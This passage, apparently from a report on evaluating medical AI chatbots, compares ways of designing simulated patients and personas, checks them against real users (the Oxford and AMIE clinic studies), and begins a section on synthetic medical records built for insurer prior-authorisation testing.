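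Bergamaschi and colleagues compared 56 combinations of model and set-up, but the physicians rated plans from only one, so the correction of −2.5 points applies only to that one. Gemini models also wrote the cases, checked them and graded the answers. Grading against a reference answer probably leaves less room for favouritism than open ranking does, although Ansari and colleagues cite research in which favouritism persisted even with yes-or-no criteria. Working alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Gemini 3.7 Flash by 1.3 points, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the grader. Without physician ratings of both models' plans, there is no way to tell how much of that lead is real.

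## Psychiatric intake and health literacy: choosing simulated patients

The Google test cases give a system all the details it needs in one message. In a conversation, the system has to draw those details out, and some patients make this much harder than others. An evaluator who uses simulated patients therefore has to decide which personas to write.

Each persona specifies both what is wrong with the patient and how the patient communicates. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026), one patient mentions "my morning pill for my nerves" and another reports taking 20 mg of fluoxetine for generalised anxiety disorder, though both could be describing the same treatment.

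Evaluators who want to explain a failure vary either the content of the case or the patient's manner and hold the other fixed, as with the friend's remark in the ChatGPT Health study. If a chatbot gives good advice to a calm 30-year-old with a cold and bad advice to a frightened 70-year-old with heart failure, the illness, the age or the fear could be the reason. Evaluators can test whether fear matters by making the same 70-year-old calm, and can find which illnesses the chatbot misses by giving patients with different illnesses the same manner.

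### 128 psychiatric patients and three rounds of review

In a psychiatric intake interview, a clinician takes the patient's history and identifies possible diagnoses. Few laboratory tests can confirm a psychiatric diagnosis, so failing to ask a question can be a serious error. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built a set of simulated patients to test this skill (*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, 2026).

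Clinicians specified 128 simulated patients, four for each combination of eight domains and four difficulty tiers. Six domains cover psychiatric diagnoses, such as mood disorders and substance use. The other two cover physical illnesses that look psychiatric and encounters with an ethical or legal conflict. The specifications also covered a range of demographic backgrounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned each specification into a role for the simulated patient and a scoring guide listing 7 to 12 things the interviewer should do.

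One patient is a 27-year-old software developer whose employer wants a psychiatric clearance after he sent grandiose emails to the executives. High-dose steroids for his asthma have made him manic. He is openly hostile from the start, but the interviewer has to ask to learn that he sleeps one or two hours a night. He mentions the steroids only after the interviewer has acknowledged his frustration and explained the medical reason for the question. Lithium, a common treatment for mania, could be dangerous for him because his blood pressure drugs can raise it to toxic levels.

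Three psychiatrists from a panel of 54 reviewed each simulated patient against eight criteria, including whether such a patient could exist, whether the diagnosis and treatment were right, and whether a real patient would hold back the same facts. In the first round they approved 89 cases, sent back 38 for revision and rejected one. They approved 27 of the revised cases in the second round and the other 11 in the third, for a total of 127. About 30% of the cases needed changes, even though clinicians had specified every case.

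The reviewers also moved several cases to a different difficulty tier. The table shows the revised tiers and the scores of two versions of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models: the ordinary version and one trained on tens of thousands of simulated patients. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include penalties for safety failures.

| Tier | Typical difficulty | Cases before and after review | Ordinary model | Trained model |
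|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Textbook illness, cooperative patient | 32 → 29 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Medium | One complication | 32 → 32 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Hard | Unusual or multiple illnesses, some hostility | 32 → 36 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Edge | Hidden physical causes, dangerous drug combinations, concealed crises | 32 → 30 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The reviewers' agreement score, 0.93 on a statistic called Gwet's AC1, shows that they rarely failed anything, but it is weak evidence that two of them would find the same flaw. They passed 96.2% of the items they judged, and reviewers who passed items at random at that rate would agree 92.7% of the time. If the statistic treats each judgement as pass or fail, 0.93 corresponds to agreement of about 93.5%, which is only slightly more.

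Both models did worse as the tiers got harder, which suggests that the tiers track difficulty. But the patients' clinical content and manner get harder together. An Edge patient has a more obscure illness and riskier drugs than an Easy one, and is also more likely to deny being ill. The drop from 0.65 to 0.51 could come from any of these. The grid makes sure that every domain has difficult patients, but to explain the drop, a tester would also need to run the same patients behaving cooperatively.

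The trained model still left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of interviews, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. For a separate stress test, panels of clinicians agreed on lists of 21 safety risks and 18 relational skills. The researchers used these lists to create 256 difficult simulated patients. The trained model failed to send patients to urgent care when they needed it in 12.9% of these cases, and the ordinary model in 30.5%. The trained model's failures were most common when the patient hid a crisis behind harmless-sounding physical complaints.

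Two other results make the simulated scores less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the cases and graded the interviews. When an OpenAI model graded them instead, the trained model's lead shrank from 0.27 to 0.17. When psychiatrists played 60 of the patients, Gemini again rated the trained model higher, but by less than with simulated patients, and the cases that improved most were mostly different ones (a correlation of 0.14). Simulated patients may therefore show which of two models is better but not which kinds of patient each handles badly.

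### The same patients at three levels of health literacy

Shawon and colleagues varied the patient's manner to test a decision aid for choosing an antidepressant. The aid interviews the patient, matches each answer to a standard list of diagnoses, drugs and procedures, and passes only the top-ranked match to the program that recommends a drug, so a correct term ranked second has no effect on the recommendation.

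The team created 60 medical profiles from the health records of Americans with major depression. They had a model express each profile in five ways: with limited, functional or proficient health literacy, in the flat, withdrawn style of depression, or with the repeated worries of someone with health anxiety. Separately, they varied whether the simulated patients were cooperative, distracted or hostile.

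Testing all 60 profiles with every combination of the five ways of speaking and three behaviours would have taken 900 conversations. Instead, they ran all 60 profiles as cooperative patients in each of the five ways of speaking (300 conversations), and with the two other behaviours for functional literacy (120). They used only ten profiles for each of the eight remaining combinations (80), for a total of 500.

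The aid ranked the correct term first for 47.6% of the medical facts from patients with limited health literacy, 69.6% from those with functional literacy and 81.9% from those with proficient literacy. Its drug recommendations also improved, from an F1 score of 0.48 for patients with limited literacy to 0.73 for those with proficient literacy. F1 penalizes both missed and wrong recommendations and has a maximum of 1. Testing only on patients with proficient health literacy would have missed most of this problem.

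The same 60 patients appear at each level, so differences in their illnesses cannot explain the gap. But the wording also changes how much information the system gets. "My morning pill for my nerves" gives neither the drug's name nor the dose, and no doctor could identify fluoxetine from it without asking. The gap therefore combines poor understanding of everyday language with a failure to ask follow-up questions, which developers would have to fix separately.

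The simulated patient can also change facts that the evaluator meant to hold fixed. A grading model found that 0.4% of the medical facts mentioned by cooperative patients with functional literacy were not in their profiles, compared with 10.0% for distracted patients. A system that does badly with distracted patients may therefore be responding sensibly to facts the simulator invented. Subtler changes are hard to catch. When the researchers deliberately replaced some conditions with similar ones, such as high blood pressure with slightly raised blood pressure, the two human annotators' agreement on these items was 0.30, compared with 0.73 overall.

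### Thirty-seven personas in PatientSim

In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) used earlier research and advice from medical experts to choose aspects of a patient's manner that affect a first conversation in an emergency department.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Personality | Neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose |
| Language proficiency | Basic, intermediate, advanced |
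| Recall of medical history | High, low |
| Confusion | Normal, high |

Combining every level of personality, language proficiency, recall and confusion would give 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 personas. PatientSim has only 37, because Kyung and colleagues combined high confusion with just one setting of the other traits: neutral personality, intermediate language and good recall. Their reason was that a confused patient is hard to tell apart from one who is impatient, forgetful or struggling with the language. The restriction makes it easier to check whether the simulator plays its role correctly, and four clinicians rated the simulator 3.89 out of 4 on average. But PatientSim has no patient who is confused and forgetful and speaks little of the local language, and emergency departments do see such people.

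Even with only 37 ways to play each patient, the 127 psychiatric cases would produce 4,699 conversations per system. A physician who spent ten minutes on each conversation would need about 780 hours.

### Five personas out of thirty-two

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of chat assistants in six fields, uses far fewer personas. The health part has 200 cases. Each assistant discusses every case with six users, five with personas and one who is neutral and cooperative, which makes 1,200 conversations. The medical facts, the opening message and the assistant's first reply are the same for all six users.

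The five personas differ in medical familiarity, trust in the doctor, concern about privacy, patience, and initiative in offering information. Each attribute is either high or low, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations.

Across 20 assistants, the average score for asking the right questions was 58.1 with trusting, well-informed users who volunteered information, 55.9 with the neutral user, and 51.0 with trusting novices who were private and in a hurry. On matched cases, all 20 assistants scored higher with the informed users than with the novices, by an average of 7.1 points. The informed users also revealed many more facts, which probably explains part of the gap, since assistants get credit for some information whether or not they asked for it.

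These two personas differ in four attributes. In all five personas, familiarity and initiative are either both high or both low, and privacy concern is high exactly when patience is low. The results therefore cannot show whether assistants struggle with users who lack medical knowledge or with users who volunteer little. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not isolate individual traits.

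Trust is the exception, because two pairs of personas differ only in trust. It changed the score by only about 0.2 points in each pair. Trust may matter little, or the simulated users may not have acted distrustful enough. An automatic auditor found that the distrustful, private novice showed an assigned trait in only 18% of the places where it could have.

### Covering every pair of attributes

Software testers face the same problem when a program has too many combinations of settings to run them all. One of their solutions is pairwise testing, in which they choose a set of tests that includes every pair of values for any two settings at least once. This works well if most failures depend on one setting or on two together.

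Five attributes with two values each form ten pairs of attributes, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 40 pairs of values to cover. The five PersonaChatBench personas cover 32 of them. These six would cover all 40:

| Persona | Familiarity | Trust | Privacy concern | Patience | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | low | low |
| 2 | high | high | high | low | low |
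| 3 | high | high | low | high | low |
| 4 | high | low | high | low | high |
| 5 | low | high | low | high | high |
| 6 | low | low | high | high | high |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of values. For example, persona 1 is low on both familiarity and initiative, persona 4 is high on both, persona 2 is high on familiarity and low on initiative, and persona 5 is the reverse. With 200 cases, six personas make 1,200 conversations, the same number as now, while all 32 would make 6,400.

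The saving grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten two-valued attributes have 1,024 combinations, but six personas are enough to cover every pair of values. The saving is smaller when attributes have many values. PatientSim's six personalities and three language levels form 18 pairs, and each persona covers only one of them, so a pairwise set needs at least 18 personas.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that occur only when three attributes are combined. The six personas cover only 55 of the 80 possible combinations of three values, and one they miss is low familiarity, high privacy concern and low patience. Those traits describe the two personas with whom the 20 assistants did worst. An evaluator should therefore add the combinations that clinicians already consider dangerous, which here would mean a seventh persona.

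When a chatbot fails with persona 4, the cause could also be any of five attributes or ten pairs of attributes, and the evaluator has to change one attribute at a time to find it. The average score over a pairwise set does not estimate performance on real users, because it gives common and rare combinations similar weight.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well a model explains discharge instructions to hospital patients, reduces the number of conversations in another way, by giving each of its 320 cases only one persona. It balances five personalities across 16 groups of diseases, so each personality appears in 64 cases. Simulated patients who were distrustful or anxious understood less with every model. This design covers more illnesses for the same number of conversations, but each personality is tested on different cases, so chance differences between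 the cases add noise to the comparison.

### Personas at risk of suicide

Real conversations about suicide are among the hardest to share, and the public benchmarks contain very few. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with simulated users instead. Most of the team work at Spring Health, a mental health company. Practising clinicians and suicide prevention experts helped design the test. The team also invited comments from the public for 60 days, including from people who had experienced suicidal thoughts.

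The test uses 100 personas. Clinicians decided that 30 should be at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at no risk, as a control group. A program then assigned the other characteristics randomly and independently, including age, gender, money worries, isolation, past suicidal thoughts, recent triggers and how openly the person talks about their thoughts. Two language models added biographical details and typical phrases, and clinicians checked the final list.

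Nine in ten of these simulated users are at risk, so this is a stress test, but it includes only 30 high-risk personas. By the rule of three, a chatbot that handled all 30 safely could still fail with up to about 10% of such users. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, though the second adds little because it uses the same persona.

Assigning traits independently lets the evaluator separate their effects, but it also removes the correlations between them. Isolation, money worries and earlier crises tend to occur together in people at high risk, but in these personas they coincide only by chance. Random assignment also doesn't guarantee that every important pair of traits appears. Suppose one persona in three says little about their thoughts and one in eight has just lost a job. The chance that none of the 30 high-risk personas combines the two is (23/24)³⁰, or about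 28%. A pairwise design within the high-risk group would ensure that at least one does.

The clinical validation, reported in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), used an earlier version with ten personas, all written by clinicians. The researchers generated 90 conversations between these personas and three chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six at Spring Health rated each conversation for safety without knowing which chatbot had produced it. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and an automatic grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

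This is good evidence for the grading, but the results for the personas were weaker. The clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well they conveyed their intended risk and openness. A persona written as guarded may talk openly, which makes the chatbot's task easier than the label suggests. Evaluators should therefore have clinicians rate the risk in the finished conversations, and report results by both the rated and the intended risk.

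### Stereotyped patients

A language model playing a member of a particular group may fall back on a stereotype. Belli and colleagues therefore gave their personas no race and did not tell the simulator the personas' names. As a result, their test cannot show whether a chatbot treats people differently because of their race. To test for that, an evaluator can keep the patient's words identical and change only the stated race, as the ChatGPT Health study did.

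Schmidgall and colleagues included ethnic and cultural background in their cases. They chose it independently of the diagnosis so that no group would be linked to, say, drug use. They also told the model to vary people within each culture. The reviewing psychiatrists looked for stereotypes too, but the team did not match psychiatrists to the cultures they were judging. The team acknowledges that members of those communities would also have to check the cases.

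Ways of speaking can be stereotyped as well. The persona with limited health literacy in the antidepressant study is informal, hesitant and vague, and speaks in short fragments at about a fourth-grade reading level. But many people who know little about medicine speak fluently and at length. The fall from 81.9% to 47.6% is therefore between two rather extreme ways of talking, and the gap between real groups of patients could be smaller. Testing several personas at each literacy level would show how much the result depends on this particular persona.

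Simulated patients also tend to resemble each other. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations in which seven language models played people with depression to conversations between humans, some of whom were acting. The simulated patients wrote longer messages and varied less from one another. A hundred personas may therefore provide less variety than a hundred people would.

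### Risk that appears only after many turns

People may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, or after a long conversation about something else. An answer that is acceptable once may also become unsafe if the chatbot keeps repeating it while the person gets worse. Long conversations also give the chatbot more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 30 replies would have a 26% chance of including at least one harmful reply.

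Belli and colleagues therefore allowed up to 30 turns, but conversations can still be short. They told the simulated users to leave if the chatbot had nothing more to offer, and many left in apparent frustration. In the health part of PersonaChatBench, the assistant gave fewer than five replies on average. Neither test covers risk that builds up across separate conversations.

Simulated patients may also recover too fast. Hoang and colleagues found that simulated patients moved on from describing their problems by about the third turn and became steadily more positive, while more than 40% of the human patients kept describing the same problems throughout the first 16 turns. A simulated patient could therefore cheer up before revealing the most serious risk, whatever the chatbot said, and the chatbot would appear to have calmed them down.

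An evaluator can write personas so that some users mention their risk at once, some only after several turns, and some only if the chatbot asks. The disclosure rules for the psychiatric patients work like this, and the scoring counts any question the interviewer never asked as a failure.

VERA-MH's grader instead marks a conversation "not relevant" if the simulated user never says anything that suggests risk, and excludes it from the safety percentages. Some failures could therefore go uncounted if a chatbot discourages people from opening up. The share of conversations marked "not relevant" is published with the ratings and provides a simple check. Only 10 of the 100 personas have no risk, so if the share is well above 10%, some simulated users at risk probably never revealed it.

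## Oxford: the same ten scenarios with real people and simulated ones

Simulated patients are useful for safety testing only if a chatbot that fails with real people also fails with simulated ones. To check this, an evaluator has to run the same test with people and with language models in their place. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison at the University of Oxford, using ten medical scenarios and 1,298 adults living in the UK.

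### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

The scenarios describe problems that someone might have at home, such as a cold, gallstones or a bleed around the brain. The researchers drafted them from British clinical guidance, and three doctors revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care. The five levels were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed conditions that could explain the symptoms, and their combined lists became the reference diagnoses. Each scenario also includes irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what to mention.

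Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses, or about 60 per scenario.

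The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, and later had simulated patients consult the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model users, which means its success rate was no more than about 48%.

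Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That fits the results for naming conditions, where accuracy fell from 94.9% to 34.5%. It fits less well for choosing the right level of care, which usually matters more to a patient than knowing the name of the illness. The models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario, and the fall to 44.2% was much smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant.

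The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the reference list, so a model that lists five conditions has more chances of a match than participants, who named only 1.33 on average.

### Where the information was lost

In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% to 73.2% of the time, depending on the model. That is about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, a further and larger drop of at least 34 points.

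The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct. Participants therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

To study the earlier loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

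The models also made mistakes. Two participants with the scenario about a bleed around the brain described their symptoms in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care. The other was told to lie down in a dark room, which might suit a migraine but could be fatal for someone with a brain bleed. A tester who had written only one of these messages would have recorded either a pass or a dangerous failure, without knowing that the result depended on small differences in wording. Sixty people describing the same illness naturally word it in different ways, whereas physicians had to invent the ten variants of each NOHARM case.

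Scores on exam questions did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

### GPT-4o in place of the participants

For the simulated version, GPT-4o played every patient. The researchers told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge who had to assess the symptoms in the scenario with help from an AI model. It had to use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short, invent no symptoms and never reveal that it was working from a text. The prompt did not specify a personality, a mood or a level of health literacy. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total.

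The simulated patients did better than the real participants by at least 26 points at naming a condition and at least 13 points at choosing a level of care. The simulation was still a more realistic test of naming conditions than giving the model the full scenario, because it reproduced roughly half of the drop seen with real people, but it reproduced none of the drop in choosing a level of care.

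The simulated results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. The published margin of error of 5.6 points was calculated as if all 300 conversations were independent. If results within a combination have a correlation of 0.9, the 300 conversations give only as much information as about 33 independent ones, and the margin for new scenarios would be about three times as wide.

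Simulated patients could still be useful if they had trouble with the same scenarios as people. Bean and colleagues tested this with a regression, which estimates how much more accurate people are in scenarios where the simulated patients are more accurate. A slope of 1 means the two accuracies rise by the same amount, and a slope of 0 means the simulation does not help predict people's results.

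| Model consulted | Slope for level of care | Slope for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated results for level of care may be a little more useful than Bean and colleagues suggest in calling them only weakly predictive. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 means people did about 33 percentage points better on scenarios the simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong. But each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so the true value could be much smaller. For naming a condition, there was no sign of a relationship between simulated and real scores.

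All three models date from 2024, and the human data come from August to October of that year. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with human participants and 2026 models. The closest is Fraile Navarro and colleagues' retest of the ChatGPT Health vignettes, which used newer models and messages in a patient's style, but no actual patients. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users will do better too.

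Models that ask more questions might reduce the first loss. In Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), *Towards Better Health Conversations*, 130 people discussed their own health concerns with an ordinary Gemini model and with a version trained to ask for missing details. They rated the second version more helpful and more relevant, but these ratings do not show whether the advice was more accurate or whether people would be better at picking the right suggestion from it.

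### 451 people and 31 simulators

The Oxford experiment used one simulator with one prompt, so perhaps a better simulator would have matched people more closely. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The people and the simulators received the same instructions for playing customers and dealt with the same AI agent.

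The simulators were too cooperative and too much alike. GPT-4o was typical in several ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to provide names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while people gave the agent less information. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and 77.8% with the most favourable simulator. An evaluator who used that simulator would therefore have missed about two-fifths of the failures that occurred with people.

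Zhou and colleagues combined several measures of behaviour, task success and user ratings into a similarity score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. The agent was less successful with four models specially trained to imitate people or users than it was with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because those models were bad at following the task instructions, which would mean that a simulator can make a test harder without making it more realistic.

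Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations. A patient with chest pain has more reason to cooperate than a customer who has been refused a refund. But as in Oxford, the agent performed better with simulated users than with real people.

### Making simulated patients more lifelike

One remedy is to make simulated patients worse at communicating. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) adds six kinds of "noise", including poor memory, limited health literacy, anxiety and reluctance to admit things like drinking. Evaluators can set the severity of each kind separately. *VeriSim* also checks every reply against the patient's record, so that a patient meant to be confused about dates does not invent a new symptom.

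Mansouri and colleagues tested seven models on 300 cases, giving each patient two kinds of noise. The models' diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 points, and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. Most facts still matched the record, but the share that did fell from 99.6% to 93.3% with both kinds of noise at the second-highest setting.

A physician and a nurse gave the conversations high marks for realism. Their ratings do not show that the noise makes results with simulated patients match results with people. A drop of 15 to 25 points is about what is needed to bring the Oxford simulation closer to the human average for naming conditions, but an evaluator could get the same average by making the wrong scenarios harder. Another limitation is that VeriSim scores the model's diagnosis. The larger loss in Oxford came afterwards, when people failed to pick out the right suggestion, and noise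 in the patient's messages cannot reproduce that.

Making a simulator lifelike in every respect at once is also hard. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, had ten models answer the same questions from doctors as human actors playing patients with breathing problems. The actors used about 13 words per reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, but several models used about 40 words, and one used 90. All ten stuck more closely to the question than the actors did and used fewer hesitations such as "um". No model was the most human-like on every measure.

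Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this with a new prompt based on the differences they had found. On 50 tasks, the prompt made some features of the simulator's behaviour more human, but the simulator's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people, calculated for tasks of similar difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points. The experiment directly tested whether more lifelike behaviour improves prediction, and here it made prediction worse. But it was a small experiment with one simulator, so a better prompt might still work.

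### Ninety-eight patients in a Boston clinic

The Oxford participants were real people, but they were not ill. They read their symptoms from a page and had no reason to be frightened. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients at a Boston primary care clinic discussed their own problems with AMIE, Google's conversational system for medical diagnosis, in a text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in that journal in October.

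| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled during the study | 1,452 |
| Eligible patients who agreed by phone | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and started the chat | 114 |
| Finished the chat | 100 |
| Also attended the appointment | 98 |

Patients had to be adults already registered at the clinic, with English as their primary language, a single main complaint, an account on the clinic's online portal, and a laptop or desktop computer. Clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded patients who were known to be pregnant and those with mental health complaints. Two patients still had to leave because they brought up a pregnancy-related or mental health problem that did not match the reason recorded for their visit.

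The 98 patients correspond to 6.7% of the scheduled visits. They were younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits.

A doctor watched every chat live over a video call and had to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if AMIE caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 98 chats had to be stopped. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3/98, or about 3%. At that rate, 1,452 chats would include about 44 stops. The researchers switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model after the first 50 chats, so the upper bound for either version alone is about 6%.

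The study provides no bound for people who need an ambulance, have suicidal thoughts or own only a phone. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to send real patients to emergency care is untested. They also note that patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have changed their behavior.

The result also depends on what counts as a safety problem. Brodeur and colleagues describe three times when the supervising doctor clarified or corrected something without stopping the chat. In one, AMIE had said that a past operation was still to come. News reports on the *Lancet* version give higher numbers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one hallucination and five chats in which clinical information was added, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a total of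 up to six chats. Six in 98 is 6%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%.

A supervisor who sees only the chat could also miss a wrong diagnosis. Three doctors reviewed the patients' records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnoses, and in 10 of the 98 cases AMIE's list did not include the final diagnosis or anything very close to it. Every patient also saw a doctor, which reduced the danger. But as Victoria Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs told Hits Radio, the study cannot show how safe the system would be without that supervision.

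Google had previously tested AMIE with actors playing patients. The real patients in the clinic study rated AMIE lower than the actors had, particularly for trust, even though the patients used a newer version. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that even trained actors may make a system look better than it would with real patients.

### More people or more scenarios

Suppose an evaluator can pay for 600 conversations with people, the number each Oxford group had. Suppose also that people choose the right level of care 43% of the time on average, and that this rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The evaluator can spread the conversations over few scenarios or many.

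| Scenarios | People per scenario | Margin of error for the average over new scenarios | Margin of error for one scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | about 13 points | about 13 points |
| 50 | 12 | about 7 points | about 28 points |
| 600 | 1 | about 4 points | no useful estimate |

Using 600 scenarios gives by far the best estimate of the average, but doctors would have to write and check all of them. With ten scenarios, recruiting more people would barely improve the average, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few illnesses. Even if the evaluator drew the ten scenarios at random, a type of problem that makes up 5% of real cases would also have a 60% chance of not appearing (0.95¹⁰).

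The Oxford team needed many people per scenario for a different reason. They wanted to find out where conversations go wrong and whether simulated patients fail on the same scenarios as real people. With one person per scenario, they could not have seen two people describe the same brain bleed and get opposite advice.

Testing thousands of scenarios without people can reveal illnesses missing from a model's knowledge, and it makes the margin of error very small. But it doesn't reduce the difference between simulated and real users. If the Oxford simulation had covered 3,000 similar scenarios, the simulated users would probably still have chosen correctly about 57% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for real people.

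Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare systems broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking stays the same. Evaluators could also use the correction described for the Google guideline cases, with simulated results in place of the automatic grades and human results in place of the physicians' grades. When there are many more simulated scenarios than human ones, the best value of λ, which sets how much the simulated results count, is the slope from the Oxford regression. That slope is about 0.2 to 0.3 for level of care, so simulation would add some information, but it is close to zero for naming the condition, so evaluators would do just as well using the human results alone.

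## Synthetic medical records: testing without real patient files

Many medical AI systems work from a patient's file without talking to the patient. They use it to find a diagnosis, summarise a hospital stay or decide whether an insurer should pay for a treatment. An evaluator who cannot use real files has to invent whole records, sometimes covering years of visits.

Anterior, a company that builds AI systems for health insurers, uses invented records for about 90% of its test data. In the conference talk *Don't be data poor* (Iravane, 2026), its head of AI said that most of its contracts forbid it from keeping patients' records, even with the names removed. The talk is the company's own account and gives results without the underlying data.

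### Anterior's records, built backwards from the decision

One of Anterior's tasks is prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before a treatment whether to pay for it. The evidence often arrives as scanned faxes, sometimes more than 300 pages for one patient, with handwriting, tables and tick boxes. Iravane describes these files as a long tail of rare and varied situations. He points out that a score of 95% on 200 real files is little evidence of how a system handles situations missing from those files.

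In normal use, the system reads a file, applies the insurer's policy and reaches a decision. To make test files, Anterior reverses the process.

1. Staff turn the policy into a decision tree. In the tree for CPAP machines, which help people with sleep apnoea breathe at night, each path ends in approval or refusal.
2. A program picks a decision and a path that leads to it.
3. A language model invents fixed facts about a patient, such as sex, date of birth and blood group.
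4. The model writes an ordered list of events and medical visits that fits the path.
5. For each visit, it plans the documents a clinic would produce and then writes them.
6. Automatic checks look for contradictions between the documents. They also run the original task on the finished file to see whether it leads to the decision picked at the start.

Clinicians can step in at any point, and they often model new files on difficult ones they have seen in real use.

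Picking paths evenly gives rare situations as many test files as common ones, which helps find weak spots. To estimate everyday performance, Anterior would have to weight the paths by how often real patients follow them, but its contracts may not allow it to collect that data.

The checks probably make the files easier than real ones. The first check removes contradictions, which are common in real files. The second can remove files that the system under test gets wrong. If the system would misjudge 100 of 1,000 valid files, and the checker makes half of the same mistakes, the check rejects 50 of the 100 and the measured failure rate falls from 10% to 5.3%. This risk is greatest if the checker is the system under test.

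Anterior also leaves its files as plain text, because Iravane thinks today's software converts scans well enough. AI Engineer's *Don't be data poor* (2026), the conference's write-up of the talk, notes that these tests cannot show how a system handles poor scans, unusual page layouts or misread characters.

### Three ways to make a record

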